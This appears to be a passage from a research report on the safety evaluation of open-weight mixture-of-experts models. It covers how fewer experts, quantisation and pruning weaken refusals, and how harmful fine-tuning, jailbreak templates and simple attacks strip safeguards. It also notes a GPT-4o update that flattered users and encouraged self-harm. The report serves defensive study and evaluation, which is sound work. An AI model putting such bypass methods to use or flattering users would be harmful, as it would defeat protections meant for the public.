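Giving both models the same requests lets the developer count how many answers changed from safe to unsafe and how many changed from unsafe to safe. If the number of unsafe answers rises from 5 to 8 because three became unsafe and none became safe, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 25%. Even if all the changes go in one direction, at least six are needed to bring that probability below 5%.

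An unchanged model can give different answers when a test is repeated. Potraghloo and colleagues reran unmodified models with the requests in a different order, which changes how the program groups them and therefore how it rounds. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 17 of 472 answers became unsafe and 19 became safe. At that rate, the 90% range for the change in the share of unsafe answers would be about ±2 points on 472 requests and ±4.5 points on 100, even with no change to the model. A test with 100 requests therefore could not confirm a 3-point margin for this model.

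In those runs, the model always picked the most probable next token, but many users sample tokens at random. A request that the model refuses 95% of the time has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer in 20 attempts. Repeating each request several times at the recommended sampling settings would reveal these unreliable refusals.

### Comparing the routing

An MoE model also needs a comparison of how it routes harmful requests before and after training. The developer can run the same texts through both models and log how much their chosen experts overlap, along with the safety routing drift. Both models must run in the same program, or rounding differences will also affect the comparison.

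No safe limit for routing changes has been established, so a large change should prompt further tests but need not stop the release. If the model still refused harmful requests, its refusals may depend on the new routes. The routing-restoration test can check whether they do. Other kinds of jailbreak are also worth trying.

### Running fewer experts per token

The tests should use the software and settings that users will have, because these can change which experts run. In the serving programs vLLM and llama.cpp, an operator can lower the number of experts per token with a one-line setting. Running about two thirds as many experts per token made six models generate text 15% to 28% faster when the program handled eight requests at a time.

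Potraghloo and colleagues tested how using fewer experts affects refusals, without changing any model weights. They used 472 harmful requests, both plain and inside a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers. The table gives harmfulness scores with the usual number of experts and with the reduced number. The third column shows whether the model rescales the routing weights of the selected experts to add up to a fixed total.

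| Model | Experts per token | Rescales weights | Plain requests | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | No | 7.6 → 7.6 | 46.6 → 65.0 |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | No | 3.4 → 2.8 | 24.2 → 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | No | 12.3 → 15.7 | 43.6 → 50.2 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | Yes | 8.7 → 9.5 | 41.7 → 42.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 → 3 | Yes | 1.7 → 1.1 | 6.6 → 6.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | Yes | 1.3 → 1.3 | 10.0 → 5.8 |
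| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | Yes | 37.3 → 32.4 | 86.9 → 81.6 |

The first three increases under the jailbreak are statistically significant. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 1.8 points, so testing general ability would not have revealed the problem. Testing Qwen1.5-MoE with plain requests would not have revealed it either. Over-refusal on that model seemed to improve, with refusals of harmless XSTest requests falling from 24.0% to 18.8%.

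The rescaling helps explain why only some models were affected. In the four-expert example from the first section, the router's two highest probabilities were 0.43 and 0.26. If a model that does not rescale goes from two experts to one, the total weight falls from 0.69 to 0.43 and the whole layer contributes less. Lowering the weights without removing any experts raised the harmfulness score on all three affected models. Removing experts while keeping the total weight constant raised it only on Qwen1.5-MoE.

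Of the 101 answers that became unsafe on Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 differed from the original answer at the first token. Potraghloo and colleagues' remedy, SafeStart, runs all the usual experts for the request and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to the reduced number. This kept the change in score under the jailbreak between −0.6 and +1.3 points on the three models and preserved at least 85% of the speed-up with eight or 32 requests at a time. SafeStart can fail if the jailbreak dictates the answer's opening words. Under such a template, Ling-lite's score rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 without it.

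Two other settings, the chat template and the limit on answer length, are easy to overlook. The templates of Qwen1.5-MoE and Moonlight insert a system prompt by default, so leaving out the template changes what is tested. A length limit can hide unsafe text. In these tests, about a third of Ling-lite's answers reached the 512-token limit, and nobody judged what would have come next.

### Quantisation

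Many people run open-weight models quantised, and a model that passed its tests at 16 bits can fail them at 4 bits. In an MoE model, quantising the experts can also change the routing, even if the routers stay at full precision.

The clearest evidence that general quality can hide a loss of refusals comes from dense models. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared six dense models of up to about 7 billion parameters in several formats. A loss is "hidden" if refusals fell by at least 10 points while a measure of answer quality fell by no more than 2.

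| Format | Bits | Models tested | Hidden losses | Largest change in refusals, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
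| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

Formats with the same number of bits did very different amounts of damage. One 4-bit format changed refusals by less than 3 points, while two others changed them by more than 50, so a pass in one format is weak evidence about another. The study's quality measures compare an answer with a reference text, which is a weaker check than a test like MMLU. The hidden losses are based on a different measure of refusal from the judge's, which is why Q3_K_S has a hidden loss even though its refusals changed by only 8.2 points on the judge's measure.

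Other studies found that quantising dense models had little effect on safety. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Gemma-7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of harmful requests at full precision, 93.7% with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ, but the standard deviation was about 3 points. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that audits disagree even on whether quantisation makes models more or less safe.

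Quantisation can also change many of a model's answers without changing its average score. Hua, Lotfi and Chen, in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, studied 50 quantised models and found that up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Answers the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change. Refusals seem to follow the same pattern. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise* cites a study in which the refusals that broke were the ones that had been weakest at full precision. A developer could look for weak refusals before quantising the model by measuring how much more probable the refusal's first word is than the next most probable word.

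There is less evidence on MoE models, but it is somewhat more reassuring. Qwen's official 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version running three experts, but its harmfulness score under the jailbreak fell by 8.5 points. The 2026 workshop paper *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and found quantisation generally more stable than removing or merging experts.

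### Removing and merging experts

Pruning deletes experts to save memory, and merging combines several into one. Both usually rely on sample texts to decide which experts matter. If those texts contain few harmful requests, an expert essential for refusals can look dispensable. The SAFEx study showed that disabling just a few experts can weaken refusals. The reliance on sample texts may also explain why *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* found expert compression highly sensitive to the amount of safety data. Adding harmful requests to the sample texts is a simple precaution.

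The same paper found the strongest instability with HC-SMoE, a merging method. Merging can also reduce general ability enough to show up on ordinary benchmarks. In *REAP the Experts* (2025), compressing one model by 25% with HC-SMoE lowered its average on eight multiple-choice tests from 72.1% to 66.0%, and another merging method lowered it to 61.8%.

Pruning is harder to check this way because it can leave those benchmarks almost unchanged. *RAZOR* (2026), which proposes a pruning method, warns that removing experts can alter safety-related answers even when overall task scores stay about the same. It also notes that agreement with the original model does not show that the pruned model is safe.

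A benchmark's label can also mislead. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports scores for Winogender, TruthfulQA and Moral Stories under the heading "Safety, Bias & Ethics", but none of these tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. At 25% compression, removing experts at random raised the Moral Stories score from 52.9% to 55.5% and gave a slightly higher TruthfulQA score than the paper's own method. Because these tests barely distinguish careful pruning from random pruning, they are unlikely to reveal that a model has become worse at refusing harmful requests.

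Refusals can weaken before general benchmark scores fall, but the order depends on the model and the method. Qwen1.5-MoE's refusals weakened while its MMLU score hardly changed. Qwen3-30B-A3B became significantly less safe only when it ran two experts instead of eight, and by then its accuracy had collapsed. Each compressed version needs its own refusal tests, even if its general scores look normal.

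### What MoE-Bench adds

MoE-Bench, the benchmark behind Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, covers reasoning, efficiency and safety. It tests expert design by training small MoE models from scratch with different numbers of experts, with and without a shared expert. Shared experts improved reasoning in the DeepSeek design but not in OLMoE's, and using many small experts brought no clear advantage. But these models were very weak, and those in the router comparison scored only 25% to 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. MoE-Bench measured safety only in existing models after fine-tuning, so it cannot show which expert design is safer.

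After ordinary fine-tuning, pruning the least-used expert from each layer lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 4.8 points but did not lower DeepSeekMoE-16B's. When the router was frozen for the second half of training, pruning produced a smaller drop in OLMoE, of 3.6 points. A rarely used expert can therefore be important in one model and redundant in another.

The safety scores differ too little to support Qiu and colleagues' advice to freeze the router late or their warning against freezing the experts late. On the set of malicious requests, Llama Guard's risk scores for OLMoE ranged from 0.52 to 0.60 across all schedules. If the set has 100 requests, as the rounded scores suggest, that range could be due to chance. The OLMoE results also seem to contain copying errors. Two request sets have identical reward scores in every row, and the three rows for lower router learning rates exactly repeat the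 figures for three freezing schedules.

The choice of judge mattered far more than the schedule. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama Guard gave OLMoE a risk score of 0.57 on the malicious requests and DeepSeekMoE-16B a score of 0. OpenAI's moderation tool rated the two almost equally, at 0.27 and 0.29.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

Suppose a judge detects a share $s$ of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones. If the true rate of unsafe answers is $p$, the judge reports

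$$sp + f(1-p)$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, true rates of 5% and 8% are measured as 9.3% and 11.8%. The judge's errors almost double the lower rate but shrink the difference only slightly, from 3 percentage points to 2.6. Comparisons made with one judge are therefore more reliable than absolute scores, if its error rates are the same for both models.

That condition can fail when a change to the model also changes the style of its answers. Running fewer experts made Qwen1.5-MoE give more partial answers to harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 classified about nine in ten of these as harmful. By its labels, the share of harmful answers rose by 18.4 points. By two human annotators' labels, the share rose by 13.6 points when only clearly harmful answers counted and by 17.0 when partial ones were included. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the increase was 6.6 points by Llama Guard 3's labels, but under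 the stricter human standard it was only 2.5 points and no longer statistically significant. The developer should decide in advance how to count partial answers.

A second automatic judge is a useful check on the first, though both may make the same mistakes. In Kadadekar's study, Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the first judge, Gemma 3 12B, on 89.9% of them. None of the cases that Kadadekar had flagged as dangerous changed category.

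Human labels are most useful where the two models' results differ. Potraghloo and colleagues' annotators labelled 587 answers, including both versions of every answer whose label changed on two of the models under the jailbreak. They agreed with each other 97.3% of the time. Annotators should also label a random sample of unchanged answers, because a judge can miss the same unsafe answer in both models.

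The labels also need a category for nonsense, because a broken model can otherwise look perfectly safe on its harmfulness score. In the study of Gemma-7B, 99.8% of the answers were invalid and none were unsafe after quantisation with a method called SmoothQuant.

### One training run or several

More requests and better judges make the score for one trained model more accurate, but they don't measure how much the score would vary if the training were repeated. Suppose three runs of the same recipe, with different random seeds, produce models with harmfulness scores of 4, 9 and 14. A developer who trained only the first might conclude that the recipe preserves refusals well, even though the average score across the three runs is 9.

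One training run can be enough for a release decision, because users will receive that particular model. Several runs are needed to support a claim about the training method, or to reuse the recipe on new data without repeating every test. If the developer trains several models and releases the one with the best safety score, that score is probably too favourable, since it may partly reflect luck on those test requests. The developer should then test the chosen model on requests that were not used to choose it.

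## What protection remains once the weights are public

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight MoE model with over 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI found a similar fault in that model, it could publish a corrected version, but people could keep using the old one.

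### Users, developers and attackers

How much protection remains depends on what a person does with the weights. The table compares a user who only sends prompts, a developer who fine-tunes the model in good faith, and an attacker who wants to remove the safeguards.

| Protection | User | Developer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, including RASA, MESA and SEAL | Works, though some jailbreaks succeed | Can fade by accident | Fails |
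| Safe examples, drift penalties and refusal tests during fine-tuning | Help if the developer of the user's version applied them | Help if the developer applies them | No effect, because the attacker leaves them out |
| Separate filters that check requests and answers | Work if someone else runs the model | Work if the developer keeps them | No effect, because the attacker switches them off |
| Training for resistance to later fine-tuning | Adds little | May help against small amounts of harmful data | Fails in full-strength tests |
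| Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining | Limits what the model knows | Survives harmless fine-tuning | Raises the cost of misuse |

The good-faith developer is the easiest to help because they want to keep the refusals. The original developer could publish its refusal tests, including those on compressed versions of the model, along with reference router scores. This would make a method like SafeMoE easier to apply.

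Refusal training offers little protection against an attacker. Researchers have shown that small changes to the weights can weaken refusals in open-weight MoE models. After harmful fine-tuning, even models trained with SEAL complied with about half or more of the harmful requests.

A model's size also offers some protection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But one such attacker can publish a modified version, which others can then use without doing the fine-tuning themselves.

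### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The refusal rates that developers often report for a released model are weak evidence of how it will behave after someone fine-tunes it to comply with harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become after such fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

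They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also tracks self-improvement, but they left this out because the model was far from the framework's "High" level there. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below High in both domains, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparison.

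In biology, fine-tuning raised the model's scores substantially, partly because it stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Specialised fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity, because most of the models' failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks.

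OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses these results to consider two questions. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level, and OpenAI released the weights.

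The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models for misuse. The comparison with o3 could understate what gpt-oss can do, because the researchers used small training sets and simple tools, and a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model. They also warn against considering only the added risk, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach the High threshold. The finding applies to one model and to the alternatives available in August 2025, so each stronger model needs a new test.

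### Training a model to resist later fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training is meant to build protection into the weights. One method, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model so that the simulated attack is less effective. Another, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activations for harmful text so that they point in a direction unrelated to their original one, while keeping the activations for ordinary text the same.

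Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their methods resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best methods withstood only several hundred training steps when other researchers tested them.

The broadest re-test is Hossain, Kowal and colleagues' *TamperBench* (2026). It covers 21 dense models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each model and each of nine kinds of tampering, they searched for the settings that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly an answer complies with a harmful request.

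Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74. The table compares two of the protected versions with the original. CRL extends circuit breaking. The dash marks a missing figure.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst score after tampering | Average score after harmless fine-tuning | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
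| TAR | 0.76 | – | 0.18 |

TAR reduced the worst-case score somewhat, but it also cut the MMLU-Pro score by more than half. CRL hardly helped against an attacker but reduced the harm from ordinary fine-tuning, so it could still be useful to a good-faith developer.

A second experiment, by Hossain and colleagues, supports this distinction. They limited fine-tuning to 64 steps with 2% harmful data, which resembles accidental contamination more than a determined attack. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the two defences they tuned still left scores of at least 0.82.

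Larger models were no harder to tamper with. Without added protection, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. Protected models can also be attacked without fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used such attacks to raise success rates against these models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

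TamperBench contains no MoE models, so it does not show whether these defences would work better or worse on them. In an MoE model, a defence would also have to hold when fine-tuning changes which experts run.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

A model cannot reveal a dangerous fact it never learned, even after its refusals are removed, so an attacker has to teach it the fact first. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering knowledge related to biological threats out of the training data. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had caught.

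They then trained dense models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the subject removed from their training data, over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training protection resisted.

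That is a large improvement over other methods, but an attacker would not need many resources to overcome it. The 305 million tokens are 0.06% of the pretraining data, and each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Casper and colleagues note that finding suitable training data might be a greater obstacle than computing power, but it is unclear how large an obstacle this would be.

Filtering also protected against fine-tuning that undoes a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the missing knowledge did not return, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

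The main weakness of data filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if a search tool or a user supplies it. Filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

Filtering also cannot replace refusal training. According to Casper and colleagues, it works better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. It is also hard to apply where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, as in cybersecurity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty but still treats filtering as the safer option while post-training safeguards remain weak.

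The evidence from MoE models is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity content from gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced, and found no substantial difference on biology tests. This result is compatible with those on dense models, because halving a dataset can leave many documents that contain the same facts. But it shows that developers cannot assume filtering has worked without testing the model for the knowledge it was meant to remove.

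Two newer studies suggest that protection during pretraining could become stronger. Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (2026) alternates ordinary training on filtered data with steps that deliberately make the model worse at predicting medical text, which served as a test case. At 1 billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model's medical performance took over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as it did after filtering alone. However, stronger suppression also makes the model worse at predicting other text.

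*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters that process protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made the models worse on those proteins without harming performance on others, and restoring the lost performance took more resources in larger models. If the same holds for models trained on text, filtering would be more useful for larger ones.

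### Moving dangerous knowledge into removable experts

Filtering requires a new pretraining run. REX, a method for existing MoE models, instead collects dangerous knowledge in new experts and deletes them before release. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested it on Intern-S2, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. It has five steps:

1. In each layer, REX finds the experts that run more often on hazardous text than on general text and copies them, along with their router weights.
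2. It scales down the original versions of those experts, so that they compete less with the copies.
3. It trains the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on general text. The router learns from both, while attention and any shared experts stay frozen.
4. It adds two losses that send hazardous text towards the copies and general text away from them.
5. It deletes the copies and uses a light round of unlearning to suppress hazardous knowledge that remains elsewhere.

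One of the losses in step 4 keeps the copies out of the top $k$ on general text:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\bigr)$$

Here $s_K$ is the lowest score among the original experts that would be selected, $h_{\max}$ is the highest score of any copy, and $\delta$ is a safety margin. In the four-expert example from the first section, $s_K$ is 1.5. If a copy scores 1.4 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1, even though the copy is not in the top two. Training keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is 0.2. Without the margin, a small change in scores could make ordinary text depend on an expert that the developer plans to delete.

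On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of threat-related biology knowledge, by 48.4 percentage points. MMLU accuracy changed by less than 3 points. The table shows how WMDP-Bio accuracy changed after 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning. RMU is the best competing method. Guessing would give 25%.

| Version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
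|---|---|---|
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The original model scored 83.2%, so RMU lost most of its effect while REX kept most of it. But REX puts the removable experts back for this fine-tuning and deletes them again before release, so hazardous knowledge that the model picks up can collect in experts that the public never receives. Someone who fine-tunes the public version does not have those experts, so that model's protection may fade faster. Standard fine-tuning is also a weaker test than a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge. REX is promising because it works on large existing MoE models, but these results do not show that it would stop an attacker.

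### Official evaluations of open-weight MoE models

If safeguards can be removed, the risk depends largely on what the model can do without them. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST and the UK AI Security Institute, have tested this on leading open-weight MoE models.

In 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four US models on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST reported that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

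In its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that the leading Chinese models were roughly 8 months behind the leading US ones in overall capability. For cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The cybersecurity gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. CAISI reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of developing software exploits, which was higher than GLM-5.2's score. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly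 defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block these tasks. An attacker would therefore have no refusals to remove for such requests.

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the settings its developer recommended, so these scores describe the released model and may understate what a version fine-tuned for attacks could do. The gpt-oss study suggests that such fine-tuning adds little cybersecurity capability, but that result comes from one older model.

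### What developers report about modified versions

Few developers have published tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, had published results from harmful fine-tuning before release. The documentation for six of the models mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training or releasing the model in stages. Developers may have done more than they reported.

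The documentation for Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for. Z.AI has since written the November 2026 risk management framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. The framework states that open-weight developers cannot restrict access or monitor misuse after release, so they should respond to warning signs at lower capability levels than closed developers. This is a commitment in principle, and published tests of modified GLM models would be stronger evidence of change.

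### The dispute over release

Supporters of open weights have strong arguments that do not depend on permanent safeguards. Researchers need the weights to measure routing, trace refusals to particular experts or test whether a defence survives fine-tuning. Outsiders can check a developer's claims without asking permission. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run these models on their own systems to find vulnerabilities and respond to attacks, without sending sensitive data to another company. Open weights also let smaller companies and poorer countries build on advanced models, which spreads control over the technology.

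Those who want stricter conditions argue that release should depend on what the most dangerous users could do with the model, because nobody can recall published weights. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute described open-weight systems as essential to open research but warned that harmful capabilities could spread rapidly and irreversibly.

Much of the disagreement is about what a new release should be compared with. If a similar open model already exists, the release may add little risk, which was part of OpenAI's case for gpt-oss. If only closed models are as capable, the release gives attackers similar abilities without monitoring or enforced refusals. A limit on absolute capability would prevent the gradual build-up that Wallace and colleagues warn about, but it could also block a release that helps defenders more than attackers.

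Better evidence could narrow the dispute. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open models add beyond that from closed ones. They argue that some models might be too dangerous to release even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might hinder research or concentrate power. They suggest widening access in stages, starting with a small group of testers. This gives outsiders time to find problems, and the developer can still change the safeguards or cancel the release if fine-tuned versions are more dangerous than expected.
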